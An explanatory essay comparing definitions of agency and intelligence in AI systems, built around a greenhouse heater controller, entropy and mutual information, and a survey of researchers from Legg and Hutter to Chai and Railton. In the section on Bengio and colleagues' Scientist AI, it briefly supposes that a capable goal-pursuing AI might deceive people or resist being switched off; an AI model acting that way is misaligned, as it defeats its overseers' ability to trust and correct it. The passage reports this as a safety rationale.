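# Agency and intelligence in AI systems: acting on predictions, learning, self-monitoring and adapting

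## What agency and intelligence mean, and the loop both depend on

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. Chess programs, robot vacuum cleaners and language models that run commands on a computer are all agents in this sense. Many agents choose well because they can predict, more or less accurately, what each action would lead to. But a system could act well on its predictions and still be unable to learn from the results, detect that its learning has stopped working, or change what it looks at or controls.

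In February 2026, Wael Hafez of the company Semarx Research and his co-authors answered that it lacks intelligence, in the first version of *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*. They defined agency as the capacity to act on predictions. Intelligence, they said, also requires learning from interaction, monitoring whether that learning works, and adapting the range of things the system observes, does and brings about. They have since reworded the abstract to define agency as the capacity to choose actions that affect outcomes, and to describe learning within a fixed interface as "not enough for robust intelligence".

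Many researchers use these words differently. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) defines agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, with no mention of prediction. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an agent is any input-output system whose observations influence it and whose actions influence what it observes later. That definition would include many very simple machines. But an engineer can check a machine for each of the four capacities separately without first settling what to call them.

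### The interaction loop

All four capacities concern the same repeating cycle. A system receives an observation and picks an action. What follows is the outcome, which becomes the next observation. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes this cycle as a sequence of time steps. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later, it receives a reward and is in a new state. The environment is everything outside the agent. Control engineers call the agent a controller, the environment a plant, and the action a control signal.

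The cycle is very general. A step can last a millisecond or a year, and an action can be a voltage on a robot's motor or a decision to go to graduate school.

The two most important parts of the system are its policy and its world model. The policy is the rule by which the system turns what it has observed into an action. The world model predicts what will follow from a state and an action. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write both as probability distributions. The policy gives the probability of each action in the current state, and the world model gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A system can have a policy without a world model. For example, "switch the heating on below 20 °C" is a policy that makes no predictions.

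A state also differs from an observation, although people often confuse the two. The state, in the textbook's strict sense, includes everything about the past that affects what happens next. The observation is what the sensors deliver, which may be much less. When the observation lacks something important, even a good predictor will make errors that it cannot trace to their cause.

The interface is the set of things a system can observe, do and bring about. Abel and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations. Each set must have at least two members, because a system with only one possible action has nothing to choose and a sensor with only one possible reading provides no information. The definition fits very different machines. In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021), the actions could be keystrokes or mouse clicks and the observations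 the pixels on a monitor. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023), the interface describes a conversation, where the observations are the user's possible messages and the actions are the language model's possible messages. The broader definition lists what a system can bring about separately because that depends on the system's surroundings as well as on what it can do. A heater moved into a larger building has the same settings but can no longer reach the same temperatures.

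Where the interface lies is partly a choice. Under the textbook's rule, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, so a robot's motors and sensors usually count as outside the agent, even though they are inside its body. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. People can still disagree about where to draw it. A driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the torque on the tyres, muscle twitches, or choices of where to drive, and the textbook has an exercise on whether any of these is the right place to draw the line. The choice matters here because one of the four capacities is a change the system makes to its own interface, and nobody can tell whether the system made the change until they have decided what counts as the system.

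In plain words, the four capacities are these:

1. Acting on predictions: choosing an action on the basis of what the system predicts will follow from it.
2. Learning from interaction: a lasting change in the system's predictions or policy, caused by the outcomes of its own actions.
3. Self-monitoring: the system's own measurement of whether its predictions and its learning remain effective.
4. Interface adaptation: a change, made by the system itself, in what it observes, does or can bring about.

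The phrase "its own actions" excludes training on text that other people wrote, which is learning but involves no interaction. "Lasting" excludes a reaction that disappears a moment later. "The system's own" and "itself" exclude cases where an engineer notices a problem on a dashboard and installs a better sensor.

### A greenhouse heater

A greenhouse makes the differences concrete. A controller sets an electric heater once an hour, and the temperature at the end of the hour follows from this equation:

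$$T_{\text{next}} = T + 2u - b\,(T - T_{\text{out}})$$

Here $T$ is the temperature inside, $T_{\text{out}}$ is the temperature outside, and $u$ is the heat that the controller applies. Each unit of heat adds two degrees. The last term is the loss through the glass. Over the hour, the greenhouse loses a fraction $b$ of the difference between the inside and outside temperatures. The controller's stored value for $b$ is 0.1, but the true value may be different.

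Every hour starts at 18 °C inside and 8 °C outside, and the target is 20 °C. A real greenhouse would start each hour at the temperature the last one ended on, but the reset makes every hour the same test, so a change in the result has to come from the controller or from the way the greenhouse loses heat. The controller reads the temperature at the end of each hour, before the reset, so it still receives the outcome.

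In this loop, the observation is the pair of temperatures, the action is $u$, and the outcome is the temperature an hour later. The world model is the equation containing 0.1, and the policy is to apply whatever heat makes the predicted temperature 20 °C.

This controller can only act on predictions, so it works as long as the true heat loss matches the stored value. If a pane cracks, the greenhouse loses heat faster and the hour ends below 20 °C. The controller still calculates correctly, but its stored value of 0.1 is now wrong. When the next hour starts from the same temperatures, it applies the same heat and falls short by the same amount, and this can continue all winter.

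Learning from interaction would correct the controller's stored value of $b$. After each hour the controller would compare the predicted and actual temperatures, and raise its stored value if the greenhouse was colder than predicted. It would then apply more heat, and the shortfall would shrink. This is enough for a cracked pane, because the crack changes the true value of $b$ only once.

A loose roof vent is a harder case. Suppose the wind blows it open in some hours and shut in others, so the rate at which the greenhouse loses heat keeps changing. The controller still revises $b$ after every hour, as designed, but the new value is out of date as soon as the vent moves, so the learning achieves very little. The learning rule cannot detect this because it uses only the latest error.

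Self-monitoring would add a record of the prediction errors over many hours and a test of whether the revisions to $b$ are making them smaller. It is easy to confuse with learning, which also starts from prediction errors but uses each one to change $b$.

The monitor's alarm doesn't warm the greenhouse. A better learning rule of the same kind would not help much either, because no single value of $b$ is right while the vent keeps moving. The controller needs to observe the vent or control it. Interface adaptation would mean that the controller starts reading a vent sensor it had previously ignored, or starts operating a motor that holds the vent shut. If the gardener notices the problem and wires in the sensor, the plants are just as warm, but the controller has not adapted its interface. The controller can adapt this way only if someone has already given it access to a sensor or motor it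 doesn't yet use.

### Entropy and mutual information

So far, "uncertainty" and "prediction" have had their ordinary meanings. Some proposals for measuring agency and intelligence quantify them using information theory, which Claude Shannon set out in 1948. Two coins are enough to explain the main quantities.

Toss a fair coin and keep it covered. Anyone who has to guess the result faces one bit of uncertainty, which is the amount that the answer to a single yes-or-no question with even odds removes. Entropy, written $H$, is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits:

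$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each possible result. For the fair coin, heads and tails contribute half a bit each, which makes one bit. For a coin with two heads the entropy is zero, since there is nothing to find out.

Now put a second coin beside the first, always with the same face up. Considered alone, the copy is as uncertain as the original: it shows heads half the time, so its entropy is one bit. But anyone who looks at the original knows what the copy shows. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, about one variable after an observer learns the value of another, and for the copied coin it is zero. Mutual information is the number of bits that the observer gained:

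$$I(\text{copy};\text{original}) = H(\text{copy}) - H(\text{copy} \mid \text{original}) = 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

If someone tosses the second coin separately instead of copying the first, seeing the first doesn't help predict the second. The conditional entropy stays at one bit and the mutual information is zero. If someone copies the first coin but gets the face right only nine times in ten, the conditional entropy is about 0.47 bits and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

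Mutual information is the same in both directions. The copy provides as much information about the original as the original does about the copy, so mutual information alone is not enough to determine which coin came first or whether either of them caused anything.

Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, apply these quantities to the interaction loop, writing $S$ for the observation, $A$ for the action and $S'$ for the outcome. The conditional entropy $H(S' \mid S, A)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the observation and action are known. It rises when the environment becomes harder to predict. The reverse conditional entropy, $H(S, A \mid S')$, is the uncertainty about the observation and action that remains when only the outcome is known. It is high when many different observations and actions lead to the same outcome. The mutual information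 between the observation-action pair and the outcome is the numerator of the ratio they call bi-predictability.

These quantities measure variation, so they are zero when nothing in the loop varies. In the greenhouse, every hour starts with the same two temperatures, so the entropy of the observation is zero. A controller that never revises $b$ also applies the same heat every time, so the entropy of the action is zero. The mutual information between either of these and the outcome is therefore zero too, however accurate the controller's predictions are. Mutual information also doesn't depend on whether the outcomes are good. A heater whose settings reliably lead to the wrong temperatures can score as high as one whose settings lead to the right ones.

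### Weights, context and harness

If the greenhouse controller learned, its one stored number would change. Learning is harder to locate in a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, because it could show up in at least three places.

The first is the weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. They normally stay fixed after release, which is why Dupoux and colleagues write that AI models, once deployed, "learn essentially *nothing*". If such a model does not suit its surroundings, human experts have to rebuild it with new data, so Dupoux and colleagues place the learning outside the system, in the people who train it.

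The context window is the text that the model can take as input at one time. It may hold instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the results of earlier actions. Text in the context can change what a model does without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a language model controlling the greenhouse may well choose more heat for the sixth hour if its context shows that the previous five all ended below 20 °C. That adjustment is lost when the context is cleared.

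It is hard to say whether this counts as learning from interaction. Abel and colleagues formally define an agent as a function from its whole history of observations and actions to the probabilities of its next action. Such a function can respond differently as the history grows without itself changing. By that standard, the greenhouse model has the same policy in the sixth hour as in the first and has only received a longer input, though an observer who looked only at the heater would see a system that had corrected itself. Learning from interaction requires, by definition, a lasting change, so whether the model has learned depends largely on how long the text is kept.

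That often depends on the harness, the software that gives a language model tools, memory and a loop to run in. The harness passes the temperature readings to the model, carries out the action that the model's output specifies, and returns the result as new text. It might also save a note such as "the greenhouse loses heat faster than expected" to a file and load it again the next day. The correction would then outlast the conversation without any change to the weights. A harness can also let the model write and install a new tool, such as a short program that reads the vent sensor. Adding that tool is interface adaptation if the system is taken to include the harness, but a change in the system's environment if only the model counts as the system.

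## Competing definitions of agency and intelligence

Hafez and his co-authors originally used learning to distinguish intelligence from agency, but few other authors do. Some count learning as part of agency. Others think both agency and intelligence depend instead on understanding or on having goals of one's own, which they say machines lack.

Each definition can be applied to the same example, a language model that controls the greenhouse heater. Its developer stopped training it before release, so its weights no longer change. Every hour it receives the two temperatures and the record of the day's earlier hours, and it outputs a heater setting. At midnight the harness clears the context and keeps no notes. This frozen model can correct a shortfall during the day, but it repeats the mistake the next morning.

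### Intelligence as performance

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula turns this into a single number for each agent:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, described only by its policy, which maps everything that has happened so far to the next action. $E$ is the set of environments that a computer program could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds one. For each environment $\mu$ in $E$, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward, and $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates $\mu$.

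The term $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight, so an environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8 and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1024. The agent's score is the weighted sum of its rewards over all environments. Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language used for the descriptions.

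The formula applies only to agents, because a system that selects no actions has no policy $\pi$ to score. But the requirement is minimal, since even a policy that picks actions at random gets a score.

Legg and Hutter's formula scores the frozen model like any other agent, because it has no term for weights or learning rules. If the model applies more heat after five cold hours, its reward goes up, whether the correction came from the weights or from the context. Forgetting everything at midnight matters only because it lowers the model's reward the next morning. A system that kept its corrections would usually do better across many environments, so the formula rewards learning, but only indirectly.

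### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to measuring skill alone. With enough built-in knowledge or enough training data, a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task, and the result is a poor guide to how the system would cope with an unfamiliar one. Chollet defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. Without its averages and weights, his formula comes down to this ratio:

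$$\frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalization difficulty is how much the situations in the test differ from those the system has already met. Priors are the relevant information the system had before starting the task, and experience is the information it received while learning. If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tests, the one that needed half as much prior knowledge and experience scores twice as high.

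As an extreme example, an enormous table that lists a good action for every possible history in a large number of environments could score very well on Legg and Hutter's measure but would score close to zero on Chollet's, because whoever wrote the table had already put all the answers in.

Chollet also separates an intelligent system from the "skill programs" it produces, the finished procedures that carry out a task. The frozen weights look like a skill program, because the training process and the engineers who ran it acquired the skill, and the model only uses it. But the model also gets better at heating the greenhouse between morning and evening, which is a small case of acquiring a skill. In scoring that improvement, the denominator would have to include whatever training had already taught the model about heaters and greenhouses. So a model with frozen weights can still score above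 zero, but it can only acquire new skills from its context.

### Agency without intelligence

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Luciano Floridi concluded that AI systems have agency but lack intelligence. This sounds like the conclusion Hafez and his co-authors reached, but Floridi's reason is different. He argued that language models work on the formal structure of texts and not on their meaning, so they act successfully without understanding anything.

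Floridi describes ChatGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, as a form of agency that can "learn" (his quotation marks) and improve without having to be intelligent. He also uses learning to distinguish agents from mere causes. A sea wave, for example, affects the world but cannot learn to affect it differently or better.

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) sets three conditions for agency. An agent must respond to a stimulus by changing its state, be able to change its state without a stimulus, and be able to change the rules by which its state changes, which Floridi and Sanders call adaptability. None of these conditions requires mental states or free will. Whether a system meets them depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer has chosen to describe.

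Under this account, whether the frozen model counts as an agent depends on how it is described. Its rule changes during the day if the observer records only temperatures and heater settings, but not if the observer can also see the weights and the context. Floridi and Sanders accept this kind of result because they hold that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction.

The argument that AI systems lack understanding has changed over time. In 2023 Floridi based it partly on ChatGPT's mistakes. The 30 January version had given what he called a "kindly idiotic" answer when asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. Mistakes like this are weak evidence because developers fix them, and Floridi noted that this one was probably already gone.

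Floridi's later argument doesn't depend on AI systems making mistakes. In an interview with Public Seminar (2025), he imagined a person and an AI system on opposite sides of a transparent screen, watching a million-piece puzzle come together. The person sees Raphael's *The School of Athens* appear. On the machine's side all the pieces are white, and it fits them together by shape alone. The finished puzzle is the same either way. The analogy is a good reason not to infer understanding from success, but a much weaker reason to conclude that language models have no understanding, because Floridi assumes that the machine's pieces are blank, which is the point in dispute.

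Van Lier replied to Floridi's 2023 paper the same year in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*. Van Lier argued that nobody has yet separated agency from intelligence, because language models don't produce meaningful text alone. A person has to write a suitable prompt, check the result and correct it. In van Lier's view, the agent is therefore the person and the model together, and that combination includes some intelligence.

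This objection seems right about a chatbot in 2023, but whether it applies depends on how much the person does. The frozen model sets the heater every hour without a new prompt from the gardener, who may have contributed only the target of 20 °C. The objection also doesn't refute Floridi's claim about the model itself, since van Lier agrees that the system alone can generate text without understanding.

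Van Lier also objects that Floridi uses "agent" too broadly. Floridi and Sanders begin from a definition under which a person and an earthquake are both agents, since both transform their surroundings. Like philosophers of action, Van Lier would reserve the word for systems that can do things that are "up to" them. The earthquake is a fair problem for the starting definition, but it would probably fail the requirement of adaptability. *From AI to Octopi and Back* gives a better example, arguing that an octopus's tentacles meet all three requirements and still are not agents.

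### Intelligence without agency

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system with intelligence but as little agency as possible. It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with a second part that uses those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities to show how uncertain its answers are. The system would have no lasting goals and very limited means of affecting the world. They want to limit its agency for safety, because a capable system that pursues goals might deceive people or resist being switched off. A Scientist AI could also act as a guard by estimating the probability that another AI's planned action would cause harm.

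In the greenhouse, such a system would answer "How warm will it be in an hour if the heater supplies two units?" but would not choose the heater's setting. Freezing its weights would stop it from improving, but it would still be intelligent in this sense because it would keep its knowledge and its ability to reason with it. The frozen model, by contrast, is an agent because it has a target and operates the heater. Legg and Hutter's measure could score Scientist AI only if its answers were treated as actions.

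The sequence in a September 2026 theory is also intelligence first and agency afterwards, but agency takes far more than a target and a heater. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that a system can have a model, memory, tools and plans and still not be an agent, because agency depends on how these parts are organized. He requires five elements:

- perception of the situation;
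- intent, meaning what the system is committed to;
- a judgement of what matters now, in light of those commitments and of the people the system serves;
- constraints on what it may do;
- feedback that revises the other four.

If any of them is entirely missing, the system is not an agent. Ferreira gives the example of a personal assistant that receives a critical warning from work, a burst of messages about a school event and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. It may understand all three and still fail if it interrupts the user with the wrong one. In his view, deciding whether to act at all separates fuller agency from the minimum.

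The frozen model has perception, a target, limits on the heater and, until midnight, feedback. It is less clear whether it judges what matters, since the harness calls it every hour and it chooses only how much heat to apply. The theory would need a test for this kind of judgment before it could be used to decide the case. Ferreira proposes benchmark scenarios, but the paper reports no empirical results.

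### Agency as the demanding notion

Some biologically minded definitions exclude the frozen model. *Defining Agency* (2009), by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, sets three conditions. The first, individuality, requires that the system's own activity, rather than an observer's choice, separate it from its surroundings, as a living cell does by producing its own membrane. The second, interactional asymmetry, requires that the system itself cause some of the changes in how it and its surroundings affect each other. The third, normativity, requires that the system regulate its behaviour by norms that come from its own organization, so that an action can succeed or fail for the system itself.

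A bacterium that swims towards sugar plausibly meets all three conditions, since it dies without food. The model with frozen weights fails at least two, because engineers decide where it ends and the harness begins, and the gardener sets the target of 20 °C. If the greenhouse freezes, the plants die but the model keeps running as before. Letting it update its weights would not make it meet the conditions it fails.

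*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) sets conditions for agency that a machine can meet more easily. It builds on a 2023 definition by Kenton and co-authors, under which agents are systems that would change their policy if they were aware that their decisions affected the world differently. To have what the paper calls functional agency, a system must generate actions towards some objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes, so that its performance holds up or improves.

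Each part has levels. Adaptation is contextual when behaviour changes with the context but the parameters stay the same. It is parametric when the system updates the function that links states to actions, as when a robotic gripper compensates for a finger that has become less responsive. The highest level is reflective adaptation, in which the system reasons about how it should update that function. People do this when they abandon trial and error for a rule, or discard a model they recognize as wrong. Among the four capacities, parametric adaptation is learning from interaction, and reflective adaptation comes close to self-monitoring. Miehling and colleagues therefore include in agency most of what Hafez and his co-authors count as intelligence.

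They rate language models as contextual adapters, so the frozen model has modest functional agency. They exclude the thermostat because it cannot adapt when the effects of its actions change. The simple greenhouse controller with its stored 0.1 should fail for the same reason. But it would count as an agent under the original definition from Hafez and his co-authors, which required only acting on predictions.

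Miehling and colleagues place language models at the lowest level of outcome modelling, mere association between prompts and responses, while a self-driving car represents what its steering and braking will do. Oddly, by that standard, the simple controller's equation is a better outcome model than the language model's. These ratings are judgements in a position paper, not measurements. The paper's main claim is that a system of interacting models, people and tools can have abilities that no single model has, and Miehling and colleagues argue that awareness of the system's own thinking could emerge this way. If so, testing the frozen model alone might miss self-monitoring in the larger system.

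### Agency by degrees

Other authors avoid a single cut-off for agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science and drew four properties from them: autonomy, efficacy, the complexity of the goals a system can pursue, and its generality. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction, and it has six levels. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect an environment. An agent does not need humanlike mental states. For example, a robot can navigate a room without humanlike beliefs about it.

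Learning is not one of the four properties. They mention it only in passing, noting that advanced agents adapt their strategies as circumstances change. On their account, a system's agency depends heavily on what it is connected to. They rate efficacy from 0 to 5, based on how much a system can change and where it acts. If the frozen model can only read the thermometers, it scores 0. If it advises the gardener, who then sets the heater, it has limited influence through a human intermediary and scores 2. If it sets the heater directly, it has limited influence on the physical world and scores 3. The weights are identical in all three cases, so an engineer can raise the model's agency by changing only what it is connected to.

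Scientist AI would get a mixed result on these scales. Its answers would affect the world through the people who act on them, so its efficacy might not be zero. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also hold that something that pursues no goal is not an agent, so Bengio and colleagues could still call Scientist AI non-agentic.

*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) proposes a similar profile that also leaves out learning. It consists of goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons.

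Chai and Railton's profile of agency has seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of them. A sponge larva can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to settle, and a robotic vacuum cleaner can learn a map of a room, so both are agents with low levels of these capacities. Chai and Railton define learning as detecting that an outcome differs from what the system expected and revising the expectation. They treat self-monitoring as part of planning. It helps a system carry out a sequence of actions, which is different from checking whether its learning works.

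Chai and Railton also connect agency and intelligence more closely than anyone else discussed here. They define intelligence as flexible problem-solving and say that in nature it developed together with agency, because acting is a way of testing expectations. They cite AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and whose developers argued that it improved as they removed human input. On this view, the frozen model is an agent that scores poorly on learning and has lost the main process through which agency makes a system more intelligent. Chai and Railton write that static models are "no longer sufficient" for new tasks in new environments, and they point to methods that let a model keep training while in use.

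### Where each definition puts the capacities

The table shows whether each definition links learning, self-monitoring and adapting to agency, to intelligence or to neither. "Neither" means that the definition does not use the capacity as a criterion for agency or intelligence.

| Definition | Learning | Self-monitoring | Interface adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hafez and colleagues, first version | Intelligence | Intelligence | Intelligence |
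| Legg and Hutter | Intelligence, only through reward | Neither | Neither |
| Chollet | Intelligence | Neither | Neither |
| Floridi | Agency | Neither, though reflection goes with intelligence | Neither |
| Bengio and colleagues | Intelligence, from data and not from its own actions | Neither | Neither |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Neither | Neither | Agency, in part: the system changes how it and its surroundings interact |
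| Miehling and colleagues | Agency | Agency, at the highest level | Neither |
| Ferreira | Agency, as feedback | Agency, in part: the system monitors its own condition | Neither |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Chai and Railton | Agency, and intelligence through it | Agency, but of plans | Neither |

The definitions disagree most about whether learning belongs to agency or intelligence. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) places it under agency, defining "computational agency" to include learning from the environment without continuous human instruction. Few definitions mention interface adaptation. Apart from the work of Hafez and his co-authors, the closest match is in *AI and the Relationship Between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, which denies that current AI has genuine agency partly because it cannot authentically shape its engagement with the world.

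### Is the dispute only about words?

Some evidence supports the objection that the disagreements in a table like this are only about vocabulary, not about the machines. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, describes a tension between how the two fields use "agent". AI researchers often apply the word without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. Floridi told Public Seminar that he had once counted more than twenty definitions of intelligence.

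One way to test the objection is to describe the machine by its four capacities, without the words "agency" and "intelligence", and see whether anyone still disagrees. The frozen model makes no lasting change to its predictions or policy, doesn't check whether its corrections work, and cannot alter what it observes or controls. An experiment could determine whether it chooses its settings by predicting their results. Every author could accept all of this.

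Several of these disputes are about what to call an ability or which ability to measure, rather than what a system can do. Miehling and colleagues call adaptation agency, and Hafez and colleagues call it intelligence, but they could agree on what every thermostat, gripper and language model does. Legg and Hutter ask how well a system performs, while Chollet asks how little it needed to become good. Both questions can be answered for the same system, but they still disagree about which is more worth measuring.

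Agreement between definitions can also be merely verbal. Floridi and Hafez would both describe the frozen model as an agent without intelligence. Now suppose an engineer lets the model keep its corrections, gives it a working check on its own learning, and allows it to start reading the vent sensor when that check fails. Hafez and his co-authors would say the model has gained the intelligence it lacked. Floridi would still call it unintelligent because it still understands nothing, and Barandiaran and colleagues would still say it isn't an agent. Floridi and Barandiaran's group must therefore be judging the model by something other than these added capacities.

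For Floridi, better performance could never settle whether an AI system understands, because the dishwasher argument rules out inferring the process from the result. Evidence would have to come from inside the system. Chai and Railton suggest looking at the layers of a neural network, which can contain higher-order patterns that work somewhat like categories. These can support answers to "what if" questions, though so far only in a fairly shallow way. If such patterns amount to some understanding, then the puzzle pieces are not blank. If understanding means making sense of the world as people do through language, which is closer to what Floridi told Public Seminar, these patterns fall well short. So the dispute is partly about what "understanding" means and partly about how the machines work.

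The other remaining dispute is about whose goals the system pursues. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that AI systems have no meaningful agency because people set their "intentions" from outside, and because they behave deterministically apart from randomness that developers added on purpose. The point about determinism adds little, since whether a program contains randomness has no bearing on where its goals came from. The point about goals is stronger, and most of the other authors accept that these come from outside the system. Miehling and colleagues say that functional agency is autonomy in means, not in ends. Chai and Railton write that people mostly specify the goals of current systems, whereas animals and people revise even their final goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place generating one's own goals at the highest level of goal complexity and don't treat it as a requirement for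 agency. Ferreira thinks that the origin of a goal doesn't even determine whether an agent is autonomous.

The definition of agency matters partly because it can affect who is blamed for what an AI system does. *AI Narrative Breakdown* warns that describing these systems as independent agents draws attention away from the companies and authorities that build and use them. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, see an incentive for developers to encourage that description. They argue that agency is a status that arises in social interaction and can change with the observer or the legal setting, rather than a measurable property of an individual. This is a good reason to be careful with the label, but the four capacities remain just as measurable. Using the label also doesn't have to shift the blame. Ferreira calls such systems agents and still assigns responsibility to the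 person they act for or, when there is no such person, to their owner.

A goal can be a system's own even if it came from outside, because people also get many of their goals from biology and upbringing. Barandiaran and colleagues give a more precise criterion, that the norm must come from the system's own organization. Giving the greenhouse controller something to lose would not meet it. If an engineer wired the controller to a generator that stopped whenever the greenhouse froze, a cold night would switch the controller off, but the engineer would have chosen that arrangement, and the 20 °C target would still be the gardener's.

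## Choosing actions from predictions

A system that acts on predictions repeats five steps:

1. Observe the current situation.
2. Predict the outcome of each action it could take.
3. Score each predicted outcome against the goal.
4. Take the action with the best score.
5. Observe what follows, and start again.

None of these steps changes the world model, so a system can repeat them forever without learning anything.

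The greenhouse starts the hour at 18 °C, and the controller's equation predicts a loss of one degree through the glass. The controller could compare a few settings:

| Heat applied (units) | Predicted temperature | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 °C | 2 °C |
| 1.0 | 19 °C | 1 °C |
| 1.5 | 20 °C | 0 °C |
| 2.0 | 21 °C | 1 °C |

The best setting is 1.5. Because this world model is a single simple equation, the controller can also skip the comparison and solve for the answer:

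$$20 = 18 + 2u - 0.1 \times 10, \quad \text{so } u = 1.5$$

Most real problems are too complicated to solve this way, so the system has to search through possible actions. If the outcomes are uncertain, it can score each action by the average of its possible results, weighted by probability. A setting that usually gives exactly 20 °C but sometimes blows a fuse and lets the plants freeze could then score lower than a less accurate one.

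### Planning now or planning in advance

Dupoux and colleagues note that a planner searches for the best action when it has to act, whereas model-free reinforcement learning optimises during training and stores the result as a reactive policy. Model-based reinforcement learning can do some of both.

Model predictive control is a common engineering version of planning, used in oil refineries and chemical plants. The controller predicts several steps ahead and searches for the best sequence of actions within limits such as a heater's maximum power. It carries out only the first action, then measures again and plans a new sequence from the system's new state.

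Looking further ahead can change the first action. Suppose the greenhouse no longer resets every hour, and the electricity company has announced a power cut for the second hour. A controller that plans one hour at a time applies 1.5 units and reaches 20 °C, but the greenhouse then cools to 18.8 °C without heat. Another controller plans both hours together to minimise the sum of the squared distances from 20 °C. It applies 1.8 units, so the first hour ends at 20.6 °C and the second at about 19.3 °C. This reduces the sum from 1.44 to 0.80.

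A planner can also learn its world model from data instead of getting it from an engineer. Researchers now use "world model" for many kinds of system, including learned simulators and models that generate video. But *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model only needs to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. For example, DeepMind's MuZero, which learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, predicted rewards, promising moves and how well a game was likely to go, but not what the screen or board would look like. It searched through these predictions before each move. If the weights of such a system stay fixed while it plans, it acts on predictions without learning from what follows, even though it learned its world model earlier.

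A world model's prediction errors grow as the plan gets longer. Suppose the greenhouse loses 0.3 of the temperature difference each hour, and the heater supplies 1.5 units every hour. The controller's equation, which still uses 0.1, predicts 20 °C, 21.8 °C and 23.4 °C for the next three hours. The greenhouse stays at 18 °C, so the error grows from 2 degrees to 5.4. Planning again after each measurement limits this growth.

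A frozen policy may involve predictions only during training. For example, an engineer could use the equation to find the best heater setting for every pair of temperatures, save the settings in a table and delete the equation. At 18 °C inside and 8 °C outside, the table gives 1.5 units, as the planner does, but the controller no longer predicts that the hour will end at 20 °C.

The engineer made the predictions and the controller only looks up the answer in the table, so strictly speaking the controller doesn't act on predictions. When the gardener lowers the target to 19 °C, the planner recalculates and applies 1 unit, but the table still gives 1.5 units until someone rebuilds it.

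A frozen neural network may not work like this table. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites growing evidence that networks trained without an explicit world model may learn an implicit one, and that some may even plan. Knowing how a system was trained is therefore not enough to tell whether it acts on predictions.

### Telling prediction from habit

Psychologists had a similar problem working out why a rat presses a lever for food. The rat might expect the food and want it, or it might press out of habit because pressing has produced food in the past. As long as nothing changes, the rat behaves the same way in both cases.

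Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated them in experiments published in 1981, using a method called outcome devaluation. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and received another kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then made some rats averse to the kind they had earned by pairing it with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and made the rest averse to the other kind in the same way. All the rats could then press the lever again, but no food arrived.

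The rats that had become averse to the earned food pressed less than the others. Withholding the food during the test kept them from learning then that the lever now led to something unpleasant, so they had to combine what they already knew about the lever with the new value of the food. The free food served as a control. Both groups had been ill and had an aversion to a food they had eaten in that box, so neither fact could explain the difference.

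Adams found in 1982 that devaluing the food reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 rewards, but not in rats that had earned 500. The same action can therefore start out depending on the value of its outcome and later become a habit. Dupoux and colleagues compare habits to model-free reinforcement learning and goal-directed behaviour to model-based reinforcement learning.

Changing the greenhouse target from 20 °C to 19 °C is a devaluation test for a machine. The planner passes and the table fails, but a larger table with a separate entry for every target would also pass. Passing shows that the action depends on the current value of the outcome, but not that the system predicts the outcome before acting.

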